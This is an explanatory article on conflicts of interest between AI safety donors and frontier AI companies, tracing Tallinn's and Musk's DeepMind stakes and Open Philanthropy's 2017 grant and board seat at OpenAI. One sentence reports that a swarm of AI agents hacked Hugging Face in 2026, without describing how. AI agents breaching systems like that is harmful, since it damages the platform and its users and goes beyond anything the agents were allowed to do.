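# Financial ties between AI safety donors and frontier AI companies

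## How a donor's stake in an AI company can become a conflict of interest

Much of the money for AI safety, the research and advocacy that tries to find and reduce the dangers of advanced AI, comes from a few very rich people. Several of them have owned part of a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both invested early in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, bought Anthropic shares while funding safety work. Elon Musk gave money to safety research, co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI.

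Safety groups test frontier AI companies' models, report on the companies' conduct and argue for laws that would bind them. If a donor funds that work and also owns shares in one of the companies, a finding that damages the company means the grant worked, but it also lowers the value of the donor's shares. It is an open question whether the prospect of that loss makes the groups look less closely.

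### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993), distinguishes the primary interest, which is the duty that comes with a role, from secondary interests such as money, promotion and favours to friends. Primary interests include a doctor's duty to patients and a scientist's duty to report results honestly. TRREE's research-ethics glossary, *Conflict of interest*, keeps Thompson's wording that a conflict exists where judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest".

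The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which draw on Thompson's work, refer to a risk where Thompson referred to a tendency. Under these principles, a conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced". Showing that a donor with AI shares has a conflict therefore neither requires nor provides evidence of softened criticism.

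Conflict-of-interest rules are based on a person's situation, not their character. People with a conflict often say that money would never sway them, but according to the National Academies, outsiders can rarely discover a person's motives, and people may be influenced without noticing it. Most readers of a study also can't check whether its conclusions are right. The rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

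The definition fits philanthropy less neatly than it fits medicine. A doctor has a duty to a patient, but a donor spending private money may have no duty to choose causes impartially. The duty is clearer for grantmakers and grantees. A grantmaker, an organisation that chooses which groups receive a donor's money, usually claims to choose on merit. Some grantees, the groups or people who receive grants, tell governments and the public how dangerous a model is. In AI safety, then, the duty and the shares often belong to different people. The shares matter only if the donor's wishes, or other people's guesses about them, reach the staff who do the work.

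### Equity and funding rounds

Equity is part-ownership of a company, held as shares whose value rises and falls with the company's. A young company usually raises money in funding rounds, in which investors buy newly issued shares at an agreed price that implies a value for the whole company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large round, which raised $124 million, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By February 2026, a later round had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* New shares shrink an early investor's percentage, but after so much growth even a much smaller percentage is worth far more than the investor paid.

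### Who pays for AI safety work

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey by the online grantmaking platform Manifund, lists 2025 totals for eight funders, which add up to about $566 million.

| Funder | 2025 giving | Share of total | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | $409m | 72% | Mainly Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, his wife |
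| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | A Swiss nonprofit |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | 3% | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2% | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Manifund | $6m | 1% | Donors on its platform |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | under 1% | Donors to a pooled fund |

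Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's total also includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that fund, its share would still be about 67%. The table leaves out government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which Coefficient advises. Their personal share of the field's money is probably somewhat lower than Coefficient's, since Coefficient also directs other people's gifts. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put those gifts at over $200 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion across all causes. Spending on technical AI safety research alone rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year.

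Coefficient Giving called the concentration of AI safety funding a weakness in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under its old name. It wrote that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want no single source to supply more than a minority of their money.

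That is hard to arrange in a field with so few funders, and having more of them does not always make a group independent of AI wealth. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, announced more than $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its principal supporters included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The overlap among these funders grew in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By Manifund's count, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round.

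### How a holding could affect scrutiny

A donor's stake in an AI company can matter most visibly in the choice of grantees. A grantmaker that knows what its donor owns can reject a group that wants the company to halt development and fund one whose tests the company can cite as evidence that it is careful. In March 2026, Transformer predicted that donations from Anthropic's staff would favour groups whose evaluations feed into the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published policy on the safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. It considered PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, an unlikely recipient. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

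The accusation is weak evidence, because Elmore is a disappointed applicant and a grantmaker with no shares might also doubt that street protest works. Tallinn's case suggests the opposite. His published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Manifund summarises, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could cost an AI shareholder a good deal of money.

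Groups that win a grant must later renew it, and they may leave things unsaid to protect the renewal, even if the donor never reads a draft or asks for a change. A researcher awaiting a decision may drop a paragraph, choose a milder word, or hold a report back until the company has replied. One grantmaker supplies around 70% of the money, so the researcher has few other sources of funding. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries inherent risks. This influence is also the hardest to observe, because a deleted paragraph usually leaves no record, whereas a rejected applicant can complain in public. Transformer is a partial counterexample, since its primary funder is Coefficient, yet it printed Elmore's charge and disclosed the funding in the same article.

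Funders also decide which questions researchers ask. If donors pay for work on how to monitor a company's models and nobody pays for work on whether the company should train them, the field can be skewed even if every study in it is accurate. Global health offers a parallel. Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011), in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, examined five of the largest private health foundations and traced their ties to food and drug companies. Drawing on that research, *Corporate practices and health* points to both the Gates Foundation's significant holdings in McDonald's and Coca-Cola and the low priority it gives to noncommunicable diseases, of which processed food and sugary drinks are major causes. This suggests a conflict of interest but doesn't show that the holdings influenced the foundation's priorities. A foundation might prefer vaccines because they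 save lives cheaply, and a safety donor might prefer technical research because it sincerely believes this works best, in which case each would make the same grants without owning the shares.

A shareholder can also gain when a competitor does badly, so the bias may take the form of harshness towards rivals. Redwood Research, a safety group, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. The following July, a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient's main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Smith's account doesn't suggest that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly, but OpenAI could cite this connection whenever it disliked a finding. Smith told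 Berger that some people see Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

Donors' beliefs also complicate this test. In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. Someone who invests in a company for that reason will rate it above its rivals with or without the shares, and so will the like-minded people whose work that donor funds. Gentler treatment of Anthropic could come from the money, the shared outlook, or Anthropic having behaved better.

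### Reasons to expect little harm

Many of these donors say they invested for the sake of safety. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor. In a statement to The New York Times, Moskovitz said he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety" (reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). A billionaire who is giving most of the money away may care little about a further gain.

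A stake can also give a donor information about the company and a chance to influence it. Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend board meetings without a vote. Tallinn did not take a board seat but pushed for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety specialist at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted, to get one. But by 2023 Tallinn thought his plan to steer AI companies from the inside had failed, because people at the companies avoided acting publicly on their private worries.

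Tallinn said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and called for a cap on the computing power that companies may use to train them. Moskovitz has posted that he worries Anthropic is moving too fast. Their candour is evidence that people can hold a stake in an AI company and still criticise it. It is weaker evidence about grantees, who might risk losing the money for next year's salaries if they annoyed Anthropic, as a billionaire would not.

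Strict rules would also have drawbacks. Fung and Thompson, writing about public officials, warn that regulation can miss conflicts that matter and can also treat harmless ties as conflicts, typically because regulators ignore what a ban would destroy. Barring anyone who had invested in a frontier AI company from funding safety work would have put most of the 2025 safety funding in doubt.

### An example with invented numbers

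Suppose a donor owns 1% of an AI company worth $500 billion and gives $50 million a year to safety groups. The stake is worth $5 billion, so if the share price falls by 10%, the donor loses $500 million, as much as ten years of grants.

Not every critical report threatens the donor. Share prices often move by 1% in a day for no clear reason, and most safety research does not move them at all. If one investigation has a 1-in-100 chance of causing the 10% fall, its expected cost to the donor is $5 million, a tenth of the yearly grants. The incentive is strongest where the public most needs scrutiny, in the few kinds of work that could seriously hurt the company, such as evidence that forces it to withdraw a model or a campaign for a law that delays the next one.

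A conflict of interest can remain even if the donor promises to give all the shares to safety groups one day. The donor no longer expects to get personally richer, but a 10% fall in a $5 billion stake would still leave $500 million less for the cause. A donor who cares more about safety than about wealth may mind that loss more than a private one. The donor also keeps the voting rights and decides when to sell until the shares are transferred.

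Worse, the donor's promise of shares gives grantees an interest in the share price. A group that receives 5% of the donor's grants now gets $2.5 million a year. If it also expects 5% of the promised shares, that portion is worth $250 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost it $25 million, or ten years of grants at the current rate. The Next Web argued in 2026 that a fall in AI shares would shrink the whole field's budget for auditing AI just as the need for auditing increased. The field depended less on AI shares in 2025, when Coefficient's money came mostly from a Facebook fortune. It will depend on them more if Anthropic's seven co-founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the November 2026 offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

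To remove the interest, a donor has to give up the shares permanently and direct their value to a cause from which safety groups do not expect money. Coefficient adopted such a default in October 2026 for the AI and biosecurity companies in which it and Good Ventures invest. According to Manifund, the equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy work independent of any stake in the companies that policy would affect. If the shares lose value, malaria programmes receive less. Coefficient also gives the charity ordinary grants, so it could still have some interest in the share price if it felt obliged to make up the difference.

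## 2010 to 2014: safety donors as DeepMind shareholders

DeepMind is the earliest well-documented case of an AI company partly owned by safety donors. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task a person can. That August, Hassabis gave a talk at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about AI that surpasses human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, he gave the talk mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who funded the conference. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

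Thiel also gave to AI safety. By 2018 his foundation had given $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI from harming people, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. But Hodson reports him saying in 2009 that his biggest fear was superhuman AI arriving too late to rescue the economy, an unusual view for a safety donor. The investors who worried about AI's dangers invested after him and bought much smaller stakes.

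### How Tallinn and Musk bought in

Tallinn was worried about AI before he held DeepMind shares. In 2007 he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at what later became MIRI, and spent most of a year reading them. The two met in California in 2009 and talked for four hours, after which Tallinn gave the institute $5,000. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says the DeepMind investment first raised Tallinn's concern, but the dates rule that out. Tallinn joined DeepMind's board on 23 December 2011, according to the company's entry in the British register, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*.

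Tallinn has said that he skipped DeepMind's first funding round, that his investment fund joined the second and third, and that it ended up with about 1% of the company. This fits the Companies House register, which records new DeepMind shares on 28 December 2011, five days after he became a director, in January and February 2012, and on 2 December 2013, weeks before the sale to Google. The entries don't include the buyers' names, so matching them to Tallinn's purchases is a guess.

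Musk's share count is available, but not the date he bought the shares. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* gives the main holdings at the time of the sale, based on a shareholder list that DeepMind filed. The table adds Tallinn's own estimate of his stake and values each holding using a sale price of $600 million, one of those reported.

| Holder | Shares | Part of company | Value at $600m |
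|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's investment firm) | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164m |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32m |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27m |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18m |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | not given | about 1% | about $6m |

Musk never sat on the board, but Tallinn was what the Future of Life Institute calls an "investor director", which gave him more say than his 1% of the shares would suggest. Legg and Suleyman became directors on the same day as Tallinn, giving the founders three of the five seats. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund held the fifth. Bart Swanson became the sixth director in June 2013. DeepMind told Pulse that the founders "always held a board majority", but after Swanson joined they had only half the seats, so this is true only if their votes counted for more than those of the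 other directors.

### The "voice inside" argument

Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that people often ask him why someone afraid of AI invests in AI companies. He said he wants to displace money from investors who don't care about safety, and "to basically have a voice in a company". He also tries not to speed the companies up, so he always stays a small investor.

Fortune (2017) reports that Musk invested in DeepMind because he was worried about AI, and that he said he was not after a profit but liked to "keep an eye on what's going on". He repeated this to Vanity Fair, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017).

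Both men gave these reasons after the sale, Musk from 2014 and Tallinn about a decade later. By then each was publicly known as a critic of reckless AI development and had a reason to describe his old investment in a way that fit that reputation. Tallinn's account is easier to believe because he was already funding safety research when he bought the shares. Musk made his best-known early gift, $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, in 2015, after he had sold his shares.

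### What Tallinn gave in the same years

Tallinn's giving grew alongside his investment. He kept funding MIRI after his first $5,000 gift, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He also gave more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. In 2012, he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees to study threats to human survival, initially contributing nearly $200,000. A couple of years later, around the time DeepMind was being sold, he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, Tallinn said he had aimed in those years to support the few niche groups that existed and to make the subject respectable, especially in universities.

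Popular Science gives most of these sums as running totals up to 2018, so we can't tell exactly how much Tallinn gave while he held the shares. The clearest overlap is CSER, a centre for studying the dangers of advanced AI. When he helped to start it, he was a director of a company trying to build advanced AI, and British law requires directors to promote their company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Under the definitions in the previous section, that is a conflict of interest regardless of how he handled it.

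The money at stake was small relative to his wealth. His DeepMind shares were worth about $6 million at the sale, roughly ten times what he gave MIRI over nine years. But Kahn cites an estimate of $900 million for his fortune in 2019, and if he was anywhere near that rich while he held the shares, a 10% fall in DeepMind's value would hardly have mattered to him. If the tie influenced him, it was more plausibly through loyalty to people he knew and liked than through money.

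### Google's purchase and the ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Fortune (2019) and City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put the price at £400 million, while Hodson and Pulse put it at about $600 million, somewhat less at the exchange rate then. Hodson calculates that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return. Tallinn bought later, presumably at a higher price, so he would have made a smaller return.

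Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms meant to keep DeepMind in control of its work. The negotiations produced the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson first reported in a 2019 article after speaking to 25 people, most of them anonymously. If DeepMind ever built AGI, the contract would give control of the core technology to a panel called the Ethics Board, so that Google could not simply take it. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for such a board, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

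Hodson describes no ruling by the board, and in 2019 its membership was still secret. A source close to both companies told him that all three founders sat on it. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions about the agreement. The board's main power applied only once AGI existed, so it could have had nothing to decide for years, and the lack of reported rulings doesn't show that it had failed. But secrecy made it useless as a public safeguard, because nobody outside could tell whether it was working.

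Further evidence about DeepMind's independence, from its ordinary business, is discouraging. In 2016 Suleyman set up a panel of outside experts to review DeepMind's health division, which handled data on hospital patients. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was window-dressing, according to people familiar with the matter. Its chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and argued that the panel was unusually strong because its members were free to speak openly. Google took over the health division in November 2018, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman was on leave by August 2019.

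As Hodson describes it, the Review Agreement covered only AGI, so none of this broke it. Hassabis reportedly also sold on the condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Alex Turner says that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. Turner, a researcher, resigned after trying to prevent the agreement.

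Any protection the terms gave went to the founders. Tallinn, Nosek and the other four directors left the board on 24 January 2014, and a Google lawyer was among their replacements. Google acquired the investors' shares at the same time, so the investors no longer had a vote. One of them may have had a seat on the Ethics Board, since Hodson could not get a full list of its members.

### Whether the voice inside worked

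Tallinn got his voice at DeepMind as one of five or six directors for 25 months, but it is much harder to find anything the company did because of him. Hodson's long account of the safety terms never mentions him, and both that article and the review of Mallaby's book credit the founders. As a director, Tallinn had every chance to back them in private and may have done so, but Hassabis did not need an investor to make him want to keep control of DeepMind.

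Tallinn's later assessment counts against the strategy. In a 2019 Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, he said OpenAI was in a much better position than DeepMind to build safety into its work because its founders had worried about safety from the start, "whereas DeepMind tacked this capability on later". He had been on DeepMind's board from the end of its first year until the sale, when an insider should have had the best chance of getting safety built in early. He did vouch for the competence of DeepMind's safety staff, whom he talked to a lot.

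Displacing careless investors is no better a reason for the investments. This displacement happens only if a company raises a fixed amount, so that each pound from an investor worried about safety replaces a pound from someone else. If DeepMind sold more shares to fit Tallinn and Musk in, their money added to its funds. Even if the amount was fixed, they kept other investors out of only about 4% of the company, while Founders Fund held more than a quarter. Tallinn's rule of keeping his stakes small weakens the argument further, because a stake too small to speed a company up is also too small to keep many other investors out.

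Tallinn kept to that rule, but its effect was small compared with that of the sale. Google gave DeepMind access to its cash and computing power, and in 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone. According to Fortune, the purchase set off an expensive race for AI specialists in Silicon Valley. Tallinn had one vote in six and 1% of the shares, which was not enough to block the deal, and there is no public record of how he voted. In 2019 he said Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had a culture "effectively against talking about safety". Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023.

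The case for investing in order to monitor a company is stronger. Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011 and still speaks of him with respect, though he no longer owns the shares. But he may not have needed shares to build that relationship. Semafor reports that Tallinn met regularly with Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to fund its safety research, but never put money in, though Kahn lists him as an early OpenAI backer. If Semafor is right, Tallinn had much the same access at a company where he owned nothing, perhaps because he was rich and took the researchers' worries seriously. Musk owned 3% of DeepMind and had no board seat, and it isn't clear what he learned as a shareholder that he could not have learned by asking. He later wanted his own laboratory and helped start OpenAI in 2015.

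A strategy that relies on staying inside a company has to allow for a sale or stock market listing, since successful young companies normally end up with one or the other. DeepMind may still have been a poor test of that strategy, because the sale cut it short after two years. Tallinn tried again with Anthropic in 2021. In the 2026 interview, he said that each stakeholder there had less and less voice as the board grew, so investors can lose influence even without a sale.

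### Whether his grantees went easier on DeepMind

No record shows whether the groups Tallinn funded in those years favoured DeepMind. They did not grade companies. Popular Science reported that his grantees were working on topics including off switches, ways to confine an AI to answering questions, and methods for teaching machines human values. Such research rarely requires an opinion on a particular company, so there are few judgements to check for favouritism.

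A fair test would compare what Tallinn's grantees and similar groups he didn't fund wrote about DeepMind before and after January 2014, when his financial interest ended. The results would be hard to interpret, because Google acquired DeepMind that same month, which gave critics new reasons to complain. DeepMind also had no close rival until OpenAI appeared in 2015, so there is no earlier writing about a similar company to compare for tone. Tallinn's blunt remarks in 2019 don't help either, because he no longer held DeepMind shares.

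The tie is public today. The Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge, both describe him as a former DeepMind director in their biographies of him. Because they describe the role as a past one, these pages don't show whether people who read the publications of the groups he funded knew about it while he was on the board.

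## 2017 to 2021: Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI to try to influence it. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy no ownership. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy therefore had no investment to protect, but Karnofsky still had a conflict of interest. As a director he had a duty to OpenAI, and he ran an organisation that decided whether OpenAI's potential critics got grants. He had friends and family connections at the lab. Open Philanthropy had also staked some of its reputation on the judgment that OpenAI deserved the money.

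### What the money bought

The grant record of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, lists $10 million a year for three years. The grant was general support, so OpenAI didn't have to spend it on safety. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy thought a plain donation would probably do some good, but it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It also acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI. Much of the grant would therefore fund that work, even though its purpose was to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

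The grant was large for both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. According to an OpenAI blog post cited by Fortune (2024), the nonprofit received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. If the $90 million includes Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant made up roughly a fifth of total donations.

The AI safety field was small too. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, cites estimates of AI safety funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. By those estimates, the funding averaged less than $50 million a year over the seven years before 2021. The grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year, was equal to at least a fifth of that.

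### Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties in its public write-up of the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Daniela had helped bring Karnofsky together with his main donors, and Moskovitz has thanked her for "luring him to San Francisco" for their first meeting.

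Open Philanthropy's disclosure was frank, and the organization generally stopped publishing such statements that August. But the disclosure did not remove Karnofsky from the decision. Open Philanthropy's practice was to consider conflicts internally without requiring the people who had them to step aside, and Karnofsky took the board seat himself.

The two advisers were also in an awkward position, because the grant helped fund their employer. Even if neither advised on the grant, Open Philanthropy's understanding of the field came partly from people who had chosen to work at OpenAI.

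In the grant's defence, Open Philanthropy may have known the lab well enough to judge it because of these friendships, and few people in 2017 understood both AI research and its possible dangers. That is a good reason to ask Amodei and Christiano for their views, but a weaker one for Karnofsky to sit on the board, since a colleague with no family connection to the lab might have done so.

The ties grew closer during Karnofsky's term as a director. His partner, Daniela Amodei, joined OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice-presidents there. The managers Karnofsky helped to oversee now included her. There is no sign that the grant had anything to do with the promotions, but a director in that position would find it hard to judge the management impartially, or to convince others that he had.

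### The argument over buying influence

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. A vote on a small lab's board might matter a great deal if the lab later became powerful. As a nonprofit, OpenAI also had no shareholders who could sell it. This seemed to offer some protection against a repeat of what happened at DeepMind, where Tallinn left the board when Google bought the company.

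One objection to the grant is that it endorsed OpenAI. A large gift from a leading safety funder suggested to researchers worried about AI that OpenAI was a responsible place to work, regardless of what Karnofsky changed as a board member. By 2021, according to *Gods and Demons*, people on online effective altruism and AI safety forums were encouraging others to join the big labs and shape them from within. Open Philanthropy's example may have encouraged this, though it is impossible to say how many people it influenced.

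Critics also argue that the money sped up AI development, which Moskovitz disputes. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, the other early donors might have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without it at effectively zero, and said he hoped the grant had slowed things down. As he remembered it, Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in and wouldn't have minded a refusal.

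Emails from the time support part of Moskovitz's account. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's response to it. In January 2018, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". If OpenAI had been short of donations, it would probably have turned to investors, as Moskovitz says.

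His suggestion that other donors might have filled the gap is less convincing. In September 2017, Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions of dollars in donations. The founders had announced a $1 billion funding commitment in 2015, but the nonprofit raised only about $135 million.

How much $30 million could speed up a lab also depends on how research succeeds. A critic of the grant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. Thirty draws give a 26% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI's other donors had given enough for about 105 draws, and thirty more would raise its chance from 65% to 74%.

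With these invented numbers, the grant makes a breakthrough somewhat more likely but far from certain. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, he had watched it raise money on a good story and modest milestones, so he doubted that a lab's survival depended on one spectacular result. He may be right about survival, but thirty extra draws would still produce some results sooner.

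### The first for-profit plan, 2017

OpenAI's founders began to reconsider its nonprofit structure within months of the grant. OpenAI says it realised from its research progress in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, guessed that the hardware for artificial general intelligence would cost less than $10 billion, a figure of which Open Philanthropy's grant was 0.3%.

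The clearest evidence of Karnofsky using his position is an email of 22 September 2017, in which Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser close to Musk, sent Musk a summary of a talk with Altman. According to Altman, she wrote, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* identifies "Holden" as Karnofsky, which is surely right.

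Zilis was relaying Altman's account of a conversation, and Altman may have had reasons to make the offer sound large. Still, it suggests that Karnofsky objected to the plan and was prepared to back his objection with money. An offer like that gives a funder more leverage than a grant it has already promised, because the lab would give up the money by refusing.

OpenAI did remain a nonprofit that autumn, but the same emails show that the more likely cause was the breakdown of the for-profit plan over how much control Musk would have. On 20 September Musk told Brockman and Sutskever to either leave or continue with the nonprofit, and the next day Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. None of these messages were sent to Karnofsky. He may have argued his case elsewhere, but the founders were deciding among themselves who would control OpenAI.

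Two emails from January 2018 also suggest that the board had limited influence. Musk, still frustrated by the failed negotiations, called OpenAI's board situation "very weak". Altman, who was considering selling cryptocurrency to raise funds, wrote that members of the safety team had many concerns about the sale and that it was important to get the staff's support. Employees could evidently get leadership's attention on safety without a donor holding a board seat.

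### Microsoft's billion, 2019

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft that July. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* that this came less than four years after its founders had set out to keep powerful AI out of corporate hands. Microsoft's investment was about 33 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. Even the $100 million Altman had mentioned would have been a tenth of it.

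On paper, the change made Karnofsky's seat more valuable, because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company and investors had no votes on it. A governance expert quoted by Fortune (2023) found this arrangement unusual for a business that needed so much capital. Microsoft invested $1 billion without getting the board vote that Open Philanthropy had obtained with its $30 million grant.

In practice, OpenAI now depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. A director could vote against something Microsoft wanted, but would then have to find another way to pay for the research. Open Philanthropy couldn't supply that much money, so Karnofsky could influence OpenAI only through persuasion and his one vote.

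How he used that vote in 2019 is not public. Either he opposed the for-profit arm and was outvoted, or he had changed his mind since 2017 and supported it, perhaps because he thought a company under a nonprofit board was the best option available.

### Anthropic and the end of Karnofsky's term

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and announced Anthropic in 2021. According to *Gods and Demons*, they disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation. Dario Amodei also objected to Altman's conduct, including a lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal. Karnofsky was responsible for safety and governance on OpenAI's board during this period, and people close to him left over concerns about both.

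He left the board the same year, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor. He had little choice, since OpenAI's directors see plans that would be useful to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had planned to get involved early so that it would have a say once the lab was powerful, but it lost its seat just before OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the world. A director without that family tie, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, might have stayed.

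Open Philanthropy apparently had no lasting right to the board seat, which the directors could fill as they wished once the three-year grant ended. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy research analyst, joined the board in 2021. Observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. This is plausible, but a recommendation would not have made her Open Philanthropy's representative.

### What the seat achieved

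Participants' accounts of Karnofsky's work on the board are favourable but vague. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to show what any one director changed. According to one second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy researcher said that the board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them.

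On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He thought OpenAI had also done several good things and set some important precedents. This is a defence of OpenAI, but most of it could be true even if he had never joined the board.

All these people had reason to want the grant to look wise, yet none of them has publicly named a decision that went differently because of Karnofsky. There may have been several such decisions, but confidentiality is a drawback when a director also leads a major funder of AI safety. Karnofsky was less free than outside critics to say what he knew about OpenAI, even though he had learned more than they could.

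In Musk's case against OpenAI, which reached trial in 2026, Toner testified that board members learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after Karnofsky had left the board, and OpenAI may have told its directors more when it was smaller. But Amodei's complaint about the Microsoft deal suggests that senior staff, at least, already questioned Altman's openness while Karnofsky was a director.

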